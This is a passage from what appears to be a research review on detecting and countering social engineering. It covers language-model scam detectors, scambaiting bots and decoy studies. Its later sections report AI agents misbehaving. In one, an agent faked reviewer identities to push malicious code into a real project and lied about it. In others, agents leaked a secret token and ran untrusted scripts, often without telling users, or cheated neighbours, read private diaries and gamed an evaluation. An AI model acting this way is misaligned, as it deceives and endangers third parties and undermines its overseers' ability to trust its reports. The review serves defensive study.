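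A detector like this could help a defender choose which messages to check, though a flag would be a poor reason to block one. In the worked example of a defender that questions senders, the question was worth asking only if more than about 6.5% of senders were attackers. Questioning every sender would therefore not be worthwhile in an inbox with 1% attacks. But 11% of the flagged messages are attacks, so questioning their senders could be worthwhile, provided that the flagged attackers find the question as hard to answer as those in the example did.

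The detectors that Lysenko and colleagues trained are all on the same side, unlike the agents in the game that Yang and Yu proposed, and they learn how to divide up the work. The design includes a component to simulate attackers and users, but the reported experiments used stored emails and web pages, which can't change in response to the detectors. Xue and colleagues' filter lost much of its benefit once its attacker could learn again, and these experiments don't rule out the same result for the cooperating detectors.

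Lysenko and colleagues describe another system that comes a little closer to a contest between attacker and defender. It has five agents, one of which rewrites phishing emails so that the others learn to recognise new versions. The system wrongly flagged 2.73% of legitimate emails and missed 0.20% of attacks. If 1% of emails were attacks, about 27% of its alarms would be real. However, its attacker only rewords single emails and doesn't have to keep up a conversation.

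### Simulated conversations

Researchers who want to detect deception over a whole conversation need examples, but real ones are scarce and private. For *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs*, Ai, Kumarage and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-4-Turbo write 1,400 LinkedIn-style conversations. The person making contact posed as an academic collaborator, a funder, a journalist or a recruiter. In half of the conversations, this person had malicious aims, such as extracting personal details or confidential research. One model wrote both parts in 840 of the conversations, and the other 560 came from two agents talking to each other.

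Three people read each of 400 conversations and judged whether the contact was malicious. Their majority verdicts agreed well with the model's instructions (F1 of 0.91), though 14% of the conversations struck at least one reader as very ambiguous.

Ai and colleagues then tested detectors on 360 of these conversations. GPT-4-Turbo scored an F1 of 0.75 without examples and 0.78 with two, even though it had written the conversations. The researchers' own detector, ConvoSentinel, works in three steps:

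1. A small model finds each message that asks for sensitive information.
2. A second model looks at that message and the few before it, along with the three most similar excerpts from a database of labelled conversations, and judges whether the request is malicious.
3. A third model reads the whole conversation together with these findings and gives a verdict.

ConvoSentinel scored 0.80, a gain of 0.02 that could easily be chance in a test of this size. Its advantages in cost and speed were clearer. It needed 61.5% less input text than GPT-4-Turbo with two examples, and it reached 0.74 after only five messages. But it did much worse on fake recruiters, scoring 0.75 against 0.89. Its first two steps also have nothing to examine until the contact asks for something sensitive, so if an attacker makes small talk for weeks, the third model has to judge the conversation without any results from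 them.

In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) produced 900 malicious and 450 harmless conversations, each between two language-model agents. They described each target as high or low on one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Two people and a language model rated how far each attack had succeeded. An attack counted as partly successful if the attacker had won the target's trust but not yet obtained the information.

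Those partly successful attacks were the hardest to detect. A failed attacker tends to repeat the request openly, and a fully successful one leaves a disclosure in the transcript, but an attacker who is still building trust may have done nothing that looks wrong. This supports the objection to classifiers that motivated the 2018 proposal, since a warning would be most useful early in the conversation.

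Kumarage and colleagues designed SE-OmniGuard, a detector in which small models separately examine the target's personality, the attacker's tactics and the information exchanged, and a larger model weighs their findings. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 68% for ConvoSentinel and 67% for a GPT model given two examples. SE-OmniGuard was given the target's personality and a list of possible tactics in advance, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do with a target whose personality was unknown, or how much of the gain came from the personality information and how much from dividing up the task.

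ConvoSentinel's F1 fell from 0.80 on the conversations it was designed for to 0.64 on a second set, though the second test used slightly different models inside the system. Language models generated both sets by imitating approaches on professional networks. Real scams probably differ from either set more than the two differ from each other, so ConvoSentinel may do even worse on them.

### Do simulated targets behave like people?

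The simulated targets were very easy to fool. In the clearest malicious conversations that Ai and colleagues examined, only 8.8% of targets refused to give away any sensitive information. In San Diego, by contrast, even the most effective email drew clicks from fewer than a third of its recipients.

The two figures measure different things. A conversation may persuade people better than an email, as interpersonal deception theory would predict. The threshold for counting a target as deceived was also low, since the details attackers most often asked for included full names and dates of birth, which many people would give a recruiter. But part of the gap probably comes from the models. Both teams acknowledge that language models tend to be overly agreeable, and a simulated target has no money to lose and no memory of earlier scams.

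Kumarage and colleagues argue that their simulated targets are realistic because the effects of personality match earlier research on people. Agreeable targets gave in more often, as expected. Conscientious targets did too, especially when the attacker posed as a funding agency, which the researchers attribute to conscientious people's tendency to follow rules. But their literature review links *low* conscientiousness to falling for phishing, so either result for conscientiousness would have matched some earlier study. A model trained on a lot of text about agreeable people can also act out the description without reproducing what such people do when a stranger asks for their details.

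These conversations were also shorter, at about ten turns, than the investment scams the FBI describes, which build trust over a long period. Each side responded to what the other had just written, but neither the attackers nor the targets learned from one conversation to the next, so the simulations are not multi-agent reinforcement learning.

Simulated targets are still useful for comparing detectors or finding attacks that a detector misses. They are a poor basis for estimating how many people an attack would fool, or for training a defender to know when a user needs help. Researchers could test how far to trust simulated targets by giving them messages that people have already received. For example, simulated employees given the ten emails from the San Diego trial should ignore the Outlook message far more often than the one about vacations, as the real employees did.

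### Giving advice before it is too late

A detector that reads a finished conversation can't protect anyone in it. Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested whether language models would step in while a conversation was still going on. They wrote 300 conversations between someone looking for a home and someone offering one, of which 240 were scams. At up to five points in each conversation, a model saw the messages so far and chose to let the user continue, advise a check, give a warning or tell the user to stop. It also had to name what was wrong. There were four possibilities in the scams:

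- The contact isn't who they claim to be, or has no authority to act for the landlord.
- The contact may be genuine but has no control over this particular property.
- There isn't enough independent evidence to tell.
- Everything is genuine except the payment link or other channel that the user is told to use.

| Model | Stepped in during scams | Stepped in and named the right problem | Stepped in during honest conversations |
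|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24.2% | 11.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 44.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 34.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 81.3% | 1.7% |

Llama stepped in more often when the conversation was honest than when it was a scam, so its advice was worse than no advice. It stepped in during 32.5% of scams with crude, suspicious wording but only 17.5% of those with neutral wording, which is a serious weakness now that attackers can use a language model to polish their messages. Claude named the right problem equally often whether the wording was suspicious, neutral or reassuring, and whenever it stepped in, it did so before the scammer made the dangerous request. Claude was the newest of the five models, and the gap between it and a 2024 version of GPT-4o suggests that such results become outdated quickly.

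The false-positive rate of 1.7% comes from a single mistake in 60 honest conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. If 1% of conversations were scams, a little over a third of Claude's interventions would be justified at the 1.7% rate, and about a sixth at 5%. That is tolerable when the intervention is a suggestion to check something, which takes the user a few minutes.

However, the suggestion has to be the right one. When the letting agent's identity was genuine but the contact had no control over the flat, Claude intervened in 51 of 60 scams but correctly identified the problem in only 16. A user who follows the wrong diagnosis might confirm that the agent exists and then send the deposit. Levine's probing effect suggests that merely questioning a story can make it more convincing, and a check that the scammer is sure to pass could do the same.

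Xu and colleagues fixed both sides of every conversation in advance. The scammer couldn't change tactics when the model detected signs of a scam, and the home-seeker couldn't take the model's advice, so the test measures the quality of the advice but not its effect. A defender that can only give advice relies on the user to follow it. Most of the San Diego employees closed the training page within seconds of being caught out, which suggests that many people would ignore the advice.

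## Can a defending agent question or mislead the attacker?

A defender that only advises the user leaves the attacker free to keep talking. Yang and Yu wanted their agents to write to attackers as well, to investigate them. This is a form of active defence, in which a defender engages attackers to identify, delay or mislead them instead of only blocking them. As a precedent, they cited patented decoy systems that generate receipts, tax forms and other documents containing fake logins. They thought the designs sounded practical, but the patents gave no figures on how well the systems worked.

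The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked for conversational defenders in September 2017. Its Active Social Engineering Defense (ASED) programme sought bots that would stand between users and possible attackers, detect attacks and help identify who was behind them, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry for cyber defenses* (2017). DARPA's *ASED* page now lists the programme as complete.

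### From first message to hand-over

Dalton, Aghaei and colleagues (2020), in *The Panacea Threat Intelligence and Active Defense Platform*, describe a system from this programme that handles emails, text messages and LinkedIn messages. It works in four steps:

1. **Recognise the approach.** Several classifiers examine a message's technical headers, its wording and how well it fits the sender's usual habits. Another component combines their results and labels the message friend, foe or unknown.
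2. **Keep the exchange going.** The system works out what the attacker wants, such as a gift card, and what reward or threat comes with the request. It then fills in a reply template. While the request is still vague, the reply only plays for time.
3. **Draw out identifying details.** Once the attacker wants something specific, the bot asks for something in return. If the attacker wants a transfer, for example, the bot asks for the bank's name, the account number and the routing number. It can also send a link that collects information about the attacker's computer.
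4. **Hand over.** The system stores each new detail, links it to earlier attacks and passes the results to human analysts.

The LACAI Lab, which worked on Panacea, says the system begins investigating while it is still checking who the sender is, because attackers may be easier to exploit early in the exchange.

In DARPA's evaluation, independent testers talked to the system without knowing whether a bot or a person was replying. Panacea's bots kept 15 conversations going for an average of five turns. The testers rated the bots 1.9 for human-likeness on a scale from 1 (bot) to 3 (human), the best score among five teams. Five turns is short for an investment scam, and the testers had no money at stake.

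Panacea also shows why replying is riskier than filtering. Its classifiers were right about 90% of the time. If they were equally accurate on honest and malicious messages, and 1% of messages were attacks, the bots would engage about 11 honest senders for every attacker. Dalton and colleagues warn that such mistakes can harm the reputation of a person or organisation, so they require high confidence before a bot replies as if to an attacker. In borderline cases, the bot can ask the sender for more information first.

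### Asking for more as trust grows

Another system from the DARPA programme behaves much like the deceiver in interpersonal deception theory. *Strategies for Investigating and Eliciting Information from Nuanced Attackers (SIENNA)* (Krisler, Reed and colleagues, 2022) describes bots that pose as promising victims and set the attacker small tasks. The bot keeps an estimate of the attacker's trust between 0 and 1, which rises when the attacker completes a task and falls when they ignore one or their messages seem angry or impatient.

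When trust is low, the bot asks for something easy, such as the attacker's time zone. As trust grows, it might ask them to redo a document with different margins for a fictitious office manager, or to open an account at another bank. If the attacker seems suspicious, the bot drops the request. It also avoids haggling, since discussing details could reveal that it is a bot.

Over the programme, the accuracy of the details SIENNA captured rose from 71% to 89%. This measures how well the software recognised information in the attackers' messages, so it does not show whether tracking trust made attackers reveal more.

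The bot makes little attempt to check whether the attacker's answers are true. Krisler and colleagues trained a lie detector on chats between players of the board game Diplomacy, but like people, it did only slightly better than chance. They reasoned that an attacker who invents an answer has still wasted time on it. That is a good argument if the goal is to delay the attacker, but an investigator trying to find the attacker needs true answers.

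### Keeping real scammers talking

Early bots of this kind followed scripts. One, called Lenny, stalled phone scammers by playing recorded remarks. Language models can respond to what a scammer writes, and two groups have reported on their use against real scammers. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, analysed a ChatGPT-based system that posed as ten victims by email. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, built ChatterBox, which runs social media accounts for 37 invented people and waits for scammers to approach them.

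| | Siadati and colleagues | Spokoyny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Email | Truth Social and Bluesky, often moving to WhatsApp |
| First contact | System writes to known scam addresses | Scammer writes first |
| Duration | 154 days | 7 weeks |
| Scale | 2,638 conversations started, 1,285 answered | 568 scammers engaged |
| Average length | 13.4 messages over 10.6 days, if answered | 44.3 messages over 7.8 days, counting conversations of at least ten turns |
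| Details obtained | Payment account in 17.7% of all conversations | Link, account or other lead in 16.9% of conversations |
| Human role | Reviews every message; in one phase, can edit it | Approves early messages, then checks at intervals |

In the email system, about a third of the scammers who replied disclosed an account, typically after eight messages and 3.3 days. (The paper gives 31.7%, but its count of 466 disclosures would make it 36%.) An account number is more useful than a name or a location because a scammer must give a real one to receive any money. The operators passed what they learned to financial institutions, which could then block the accounts. The evaluation counts disclosures but not blocked accounts or prevented thefts.

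Conversations that led to a disclosure averaged 23.4 messages, compared with 6.9 for the others, and Siadati and colleagues conclude from this that persistence leads to success. But a scammer who expects to be paid has a reason both to keep writing and to send an account number. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the bot would get more disclosures by prolonging a conversation with someone who is losing interest.

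For 34 days, human operators could edit the model's suggestions before sending them. They sent 69% of 2,760 replies unchanged. During the other 120 days, they checked messages for safety but sent them as written. Among scammers who replied, the disclosure rate was 34.0% with editing and 30.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Disclosures came sooner with editing (an average of 3.8 days, compared with 8.9 without), but the shorter phase may have left less time for later ones.

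ChatterBox draws out information by acting helpless. When a scammer suggests moving to another app, the bot first gets them to list the apps they use, then insists on WhatsApp. When a scammer suggests a way to pay, the bot asks for the exact account details, then claims to have forgotten a password or deleted the app, so that the scammer has to offer another payment method. It refuses to pay with gift cards because other payments are easier to trace.

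Even so, only 2.9% of its conversations produced a cryptocurrency address, and 3.7% produced an account on the payment service Cash App. Investment scammers take longer to ask for money. Getting a cryptocurrency address typically took 74 messages, far more than the average conversation contained. Among conversations that moved to WhatsApp, 36.9% yielded some kind of lead.

Spokoyny and colleagues required a person to approve the first ten interactions with each scammer. After that, the bot could reply alone, but a person had to review the conversation after every ten further messages from the scammer. A person also had to approve any selfie or change of platform. The language model cost about $2 a day at peak use, so staff time is probably the larger expense.

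### How long to let an intruder stay

None of these conversational systems used reinforcement learning to decide when to end a conversation. Siadati and colleagues suggest a fixed rule of closing a conversation after 28 days of silence, because only about 5% of scammers wrote again after a longer gap. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to a similar decision about intruders in a honeypot, a decoy computer system built to attract attackers and record what they do.

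*Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) simulates a network of 11 decoys that resembles a company's real network and connects to it. The model has 13 states, one for each decoy, one for the entire real network and one for an intruder who has left. If the intruder is at a decoy, the defender can eject them, silently record them, or engage them at a low or high level of interaction. If the intruder is in the real network, the defender can eject them or try to lure them into the decoys.

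The defender earns a reward for information about the attacker's methods and targets, but faces three risks. The attacker may recognise the decoys and leave or behave misleadingly, the attacker may use a decoy to break into the real network, or engaging the attacker may take more effort than the information is worth. High interaction tends to keep the attacker at a decoy for longer and makes a break-in less likely, but it takes more effort.

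Ordinary Q-learning treats every step as equally long, whereas an intruder may spend a minute at one decoy and a day at another. Huang and Zhu therefore used a version that takes the length of each stay, τ, into account:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r₁ + r₂ (1 − e^(−γτ)) / γ + e^(−γτ) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

r₁ is the immediate reward or cost of the action, and r₂ is the value of the information gained per unit of time, minus the running cost. γ is a rate, so a higher γ gives later rewards less weight, the opposite of the discount factor in ordinary Q-learning. Suppose r₂ is 1 per hour and γ is 0.1. A stay of 10 hours is then worth 6.3, and a stay of 20 hours only 8.6. The value of whatever comes next shrinks to 37% after 10 hours and 14% after 20. A long stay at an uninteresting decoy is therefore a loss if it delays the intruder's arrival at a better one.

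In the example, the intruder mainly wanted the database. The best policy used high interaction only at the database decoy and low interaction at the three decoys that connect to the real network. In the long run, the intruder spent 91% of the time among the decoys, including 41% at the database decoy, even when it started in the real network. Averaged over 100 simulated runs, the learner's estimate of one action's value came close to the correct figure after about 400 steps.

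These results depend on probabilities and rewards that Huang and Zhu chose, and no real intruder took part. Each step is an intruder's move from one machine to another, and few intruders would make 400 moves before leaving or becoming suspicious. Huang and Zhu suggest that the defender learn from groups of attackers who behave alike. They acknowledge that an attacker who recognises a honeypot could deliberately teach the defender the wrong lessons, but they leave that problem for later work.

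### Do decoys slow skilled attackers?

The best evidence that decoys affect real people comes from the Tularosa study, which hired professionals who attack organisations' networks to test their security. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results of 123 of them. Each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated network, which had 50 real machines. In half of the conditions, the researchers added 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but could not be broken into. They also warned some participants, both with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network.

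| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful break-ins they reported, on average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected attempts to use a well-known exploit on real machines, on average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |

Participants facing decoys reported significantly fewer successes than those without decoys. They also aimed commands at fewer real machines (22.8 on average, compared with 32.0), and more than half of their commands that included a machine's address were aimed at a decoy.

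Decoys had the greatest effect when participants were also warned about them. Warned participants set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception, and one participant admitted wasting a lot of time on this. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) adds that participants who believed there was deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated.

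The evidence on warnings is less consistent than the evidence on decoys. Warned participants chose more decoys as targets in their main attack tool than unwarned participants did (3.4 against 1.7). But *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) cites another analysis of the same study, which found that unwarned participants set off significantly more decoy alarms. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also ran many comparisons, several of which only just reached significance, and left out nonsignificant pairwise comparisons. The participants had one day and faced no consequences for being detected.

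In *The Moonraker Study*, a controlled experiment with computer specialists, Shade, Rogers and colleagues found that deception on the machines themselves prevented participants from completing a data theft and left them more confused and surprised.

### When the attacker notices or automates

Network decoys can still work after an intruder discovers them, because the intruder has to find the real machines among them, but a scammer who recognises a bot can stop replying. Scammers asked a question to test whether the target was real in most of ChatterBox's conversations, and they asked for a selfie in 20.1% of them. The system can send synthetic selfies on WhatsApp, where it met 83.7% of such requests, but it can't join a video call. Some scammers also use the codeword "alaye" to recognise one another and avoid wasting time. The bot replied by asking what it meant, as a real target probably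 would have.

Bots can still be useful after scammers learn about them, because the scammers then have to check real targets as well as bots. A scammer in this position faces the same problem as the defender in the worked checking game, and needs the checks more as the number of bots grows. But good checks would soon expose a bot that repeats itself. The email system often used phrases such as "could you please provide the bank account details", which a scammer could search for automatically.

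Automation is a more serious problem for a defence that relies on wasting time. Krisler and colleagues hoped that a busy attacker would have no time to deceive anyone else. A scammer who can handle 20 conversations at once loses a quarter of their capacity if five are with bots. A program that can handle thousands loses only the money spent on generating text, and ChatterBox's bill of $2 a day suggests that this is very little.

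Some attackers have begun to automate. *The Imitation Game* (2025), which used chatbots against chat-based crime, reports automated ordering bots on Telegram and replies that could have come from either a language model or a person. In the email deployment, 12.4% of scammers' replies arrived within a minute, so some of those were probably automatic too. Automation matters less to a defender that seeks payment details, because an automated scam still needs an account to receive the money. But attackers could use a new account for each target, which would make each disclosure less valuable.

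### Honest senders and coerced scammers

ChatterBox and the email system largely avoid the problem of engaging honest senders because neither protects a real person's inbox. The email system writes only to addresses collected by spam traps and other scambaiting projects. ChatterBox's invented people have no friends or colleagues who might write to them, but a stranger could still email them innocently. Spokoyny and colleagues therefore end any conversation that doesn't clearly look like a scam, and the bot never writes again to someone who has stopped replying. The agents that Yang and Yu proposed would have to work among a user's real contacts, where these precautions are not enough.

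Hijacked accounts add to the risk. If an attacker has taken over a colleague's email, the bot may gather details about the colleague, or the colleague may open the tracking link. Asking an attacker a question is much less intrusive than collecting information from their computer. Siadati and colleagues say the email system's operator stayed within US law and cite guidance that calls for clear limits, protection of privacy and no entrapment.

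The attackers may be victims themselves. Spokoyny and colleagues cite evidence that trafficked people who are forced to work do much of the labour behind long investment scams. Their university's ethics board allowed them to deceive scammers without consent because it judged the risk to be minimal, in part because the researchers did not try to identify anyone. DARPA's programme, by contrast, aimed to identify the attacker. Tracing accounts and websites instead of individual scammers would reduce this conflict, since it targets the organisation that collects the money.

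### What the bots can test about interpersonal deception theory

In these conversations, each side is both deceiver and target, so interpersonal deception theory must apply to both. Its account of suspicion fits reasonably well. Scammers show doubt by asking questions, and the bot responds with a selfie or a plausible excuse. SIENNA builds the theory's main loop into its bot, which retreats when it reads signs of suspicion, but this design doesn't show whether retreating works. The Tularosa decoys could not adapt to suspicion. Warned participants still did badly against them, which fits the evidence that suspicion alone does not make people better at judging what is real.

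The bots also show something like leakage. Before Spokoyny and colleagues added the local time to the model's instructions, it would wish a scammer good morning in the evening or discuss weekend plans midweek. Unlike a nervous liar's leakage, these slips came from missing information, so there is no reason to expect them to fade unless someone supplies it.

These evaluations do not test the prediction that a more interactive channel helps the deceiver. ChatterBox's conversations had medians of 55 to 73 messages if they moved to WhatsApp, compared with about 20 if they did not, but scammers who are already interested are more likely to move. The evaluations also do not show whether a bot becomes more convincing over time, or whether it would deceive a friend differently from a stranger.

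It is also unknown whether scammers show the probing effect, trusting a bot more after questioning it. Operators could study this by randomizing which questions the bot answers, and could study the effect of the channel by randomizing which scammers it follows to WhatsApp.

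## What happens when the attackers and targets are language-model agents?

The bots that talk to scammers are designed to deceive them. But in July 2026, an agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to deceive real people without being told to.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute set the exercise on a simulated network and gave the agents access to the internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

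In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent mistakenly concluded that it could solve the exercise by getting malicious code into a real open-source project, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent researched the project's maintainers, proposed the code as an improvement and created false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. One false identity claimed to have checked the code and found no malware. Another thanked the first for its independent review, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*.

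Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer. The agent replaced the code, said that the earlier version was left over from private testing, and kept asking the maintainer to accept the change. A second account then joined the discussion to defend the first. Demir thought both were people and began to doubt the warning. Running the code in an isolated environment confirmed the warning, and the maintainer rejected the change. The episode lasted 34.5 hours, and AISI has found no evidence that it caused real-world harm.

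The discussion went much as interpersonal deception theory predicts. The target voiced suspicion, and the deceiver noticed it, repaired the story and brought in support. Demir's judgement was correct, but arguing with the agent made Demir less sure of it. The evidence that exposed the agent came from outside the conversation, as Levine says it usually does.

AISI's choices made this behaviour more likely. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI says it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

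Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, but this isn't a rate for ordinary use because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages that invited other agents to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

### Did the agent intend to deceive?

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent deceived Demir about who ran the second account. It controlled both accounts, so it had no reason to believe that the second belonged to an independent reviewer, and it apparently created that reviewer to win approval for the code. Demir believed that two people were arguing. The deception about the code failed, because neither Demir nor the maintainer ended up believing that the code was safe.

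It is less clear whether the agent thought it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was probably real. Yet the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI describes the evidence on this point as mixed. An agent that would deceive only people it believes are simulated is less worrying than one that would deceive anybody, but it could still deceive real people whom it mistakes for simulated ones.

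### Trials with human participants

In 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues measured how often people fall for a language model's messages by sending phishing emails to 101 people in four groups. Emails that an AI system researched and wrote on its own drew clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails written by human experts. When a person helped the system, the figure was 56%. Generic phishing emails drew clicks from 12%.

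With about 25 people in each group, the true rates for the AI system and the experts could differ by more than 25 percentage points. The gap between the tailored and generic emails is too large to be chance, but it mostly shows the value of tailoring. The important change is the lower cost of tailoring. Attackers who wanted to write personal messages once had to choose their targets carefully, but a program can research thousands of people.

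Conversation gives a model more to adapt to. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 participants debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political leaning. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the comparisons that had a winner. Without them, it had no significant advantage.

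That experiment measured changes of opinion after a short, open debate, so it is weak evidence of whether a model could persuade someone to hand over their savings. Both trials also used models well behind today's best, so they probably understate what current models can do.

### A secret in exchange for help

Agents can also be the targets. The AI company AE Studio gave coding agents a broken pricing service to repair and a secret token that they were not to share. The agents had access to a forum of 24 other agents that held the solution, but a newcomer first had to hand over the token and run a setup script from an untrusted source. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* gives the results for 181 trials with nine models. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* also describes a smaller test in which the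 task did not mention the forum, so the agents had to find it themselves.

| Condition | Shared the token | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| Forum with 24 other agents, 181 trials | 15% | 24% |
| Ordinary help forum | 2% | 0% |
| Forum not mentioned in the task, 49 trials | 6% | 10% |

Agents were more susceptible when their instructions threatened them with replacement. Among agents told that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of agents without the threat.

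Results differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, but a model that fails 5% of the time would have about a 1 in 13 chance of doing the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have no complete score because their providers' content filters cut their trials short.

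This was social engineering by pressure more than by deception. The forum's demand was open, and an agent could meet it without holding any false belief about the token. The comparison with an ordinary forum doesn't separate the effect of 24 voices from the effect of a demand with the solution attached. A version with a single agent making the same offer would separate them.

The agents seldom told their users what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 agents that gave up the token, only 8 told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 told their users unprompted and 109 admitted it when asked. These totals are too high for the 181 trials alone, so they must include other runs. An operator can therefore check by asking the agent directly after every task whether it shared anything or ran outside code. This works only if the agent answers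 honestly, and the AISI agent's public denials show that a model under pressure may not.

### Recognising a trap and walking into it

Emergence AI, a New York startup, ran a longer test in the summer of 2026. It released the results as Emergence World 2 on September 15 (Barkley, 2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*). The company built eight simulated towns of ten agents each. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools for talking, voting, running code and transferring money (Qubit, 2026, *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban*). They had to earn credits to stay alive.

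Most towns ran for 16 days. According to Inc. Russia, the town running on Grok 4.3 lasted only until the fourth day, when all its agents had run out of energy, so seven towns faced the researchers' planned attacks.

The first was a phishing campaign in three waves. The first message was anonymous and linked to a page that promised free credits for running some code. The second used a resident's name, and the third contained the code, so that the code also reached agents that hadn't followed a link.

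In all seven towns, agents recognised the threat and warned others, but some then opened the link, ran the code or saved it. In the Gemini town, one agent identified the attack within minutes and later copied the attacker's style to cheat its neighbours out of money. Another used the code to raise its own balance. In the Mistral town, three agents filed the malicious code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. No town cleaned up afterwards. About 46 hours after the campaign ended, a Gemini agent found the link in an old message and tried to open it again.

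On the tenth day, the researchers circulated a false memo, supposedly from the town's administration, warning that human lawmakers planned to shut the agents down. No town checked the claim before reacting. The Gemini town passed its first constitutional amendment in response after 78 minutes and later voted to dissolve the bank.

Agents in the DeepSeek town did check, and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes. But over the next five days, the town's agents referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 by the agent that had published the correction.

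In the third test, the researchers tempted residents with a search tool for reading one another's private diaries and said openly that it came from a hack. Nine Gemini agents ran 185 searches, 140 of them by one agent. The agents in the GPT town searched only for what had leaked about themselves.

Emergence ran each town only once, so the differences between models may be due to chance. The company also designed the towns to expose weaknesses, including a payment tool with a setting for theft, and it sells services based on the kind of protection it recommends. The experiment is still good evidence that an agent can correctly identify an attack and go along with it anyway.

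### What carries over from the theory

That finding is awkward for both interpersonal deception theory and truth-default theory, because they treat the target's judgement of honesty as the outcome to explain. People who decide that an email is a scam rarely obey it, so researchers can use detection as a rough measure of protection. But detection may not protect a language-model agent, which might score 100% on a test of whether messages are malicious and still run the code in them.

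*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) reports a similar split. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents that had email accounts and could run programs. According to OwnYourAI's summary of one case, an agent refused to reveal a social security number in its owner's email. When the same person asked it to forward the whole email, it did so with the number included. It had apparently learned to refuse a certain kind of question but not to protect the information.

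The towns' reaction to the false memo is a plausible counterpart to truth bias. But measuring a bias towards belief requires comparing responses to honest and false messages, and the towns received no genuine memo of the same kind. Under the adaptive lie detector account, acting at once on a notice from the administration might also be a sensible policy in a town where such notices are nearly always true.

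Suspicion has a clearer counterpart among language-model agents. According to Northeastern Global News, the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested sometimes rejected people who impersonated their owners, and warned one another about them. Import AI (2026) reports that in another group of agents, working on mathematics problems, one found a way to cheat the evaluation and others later challenged the cheating without outside intervention. Agents can pass on a warning much faster than a company's employees can, though in the DeepSeek town a correction spread and the original story still prevailed.

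The AISI incident is the only one in which an attacker adapts much to a particular target's doubts. Emergence planned its three waves in advance, so they became more aggressive regardless of what the agents replied. The experiment therefore tests how agents respond to deception but not how a deceiver adjusts to their responses, which is the other half of the exchange that Buller and Burgoon describe.

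An agent without a body has no counterpart to arousal or bodily leakage, though leakage in Sarkadi's computational sense could still make it contradict itself or reply slowly. The AISI agent recorded its plans in its written reasoning, but only its operators could read that. The useful signs for the person it was trying to deceive were in the code.

### Where the behaviour comes from

These agents' model weights stayed fixed during the tests, so none of them learned to deceive or to resist deception through reinforcement learning against the others. By contrast, the players in the social deduction game were rewarded during training for changing what other agents believed.

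The AISI agent's methods probably came in part from human text. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, suspected fake accounts pressed an overworked maintainer to share control of the project. Many articles describe that attack, so a model could have learned the method from them rather than by trial and error. The agent's persistence may come from reinforcement learning, which developers use to make models better at finishing difficult tasks. AISI attributes the deception to the agent's pursuit of its goal, which is compatible with both sources. Running the same exercise on a model before and after reinforcement learning would help distinguish their effects.

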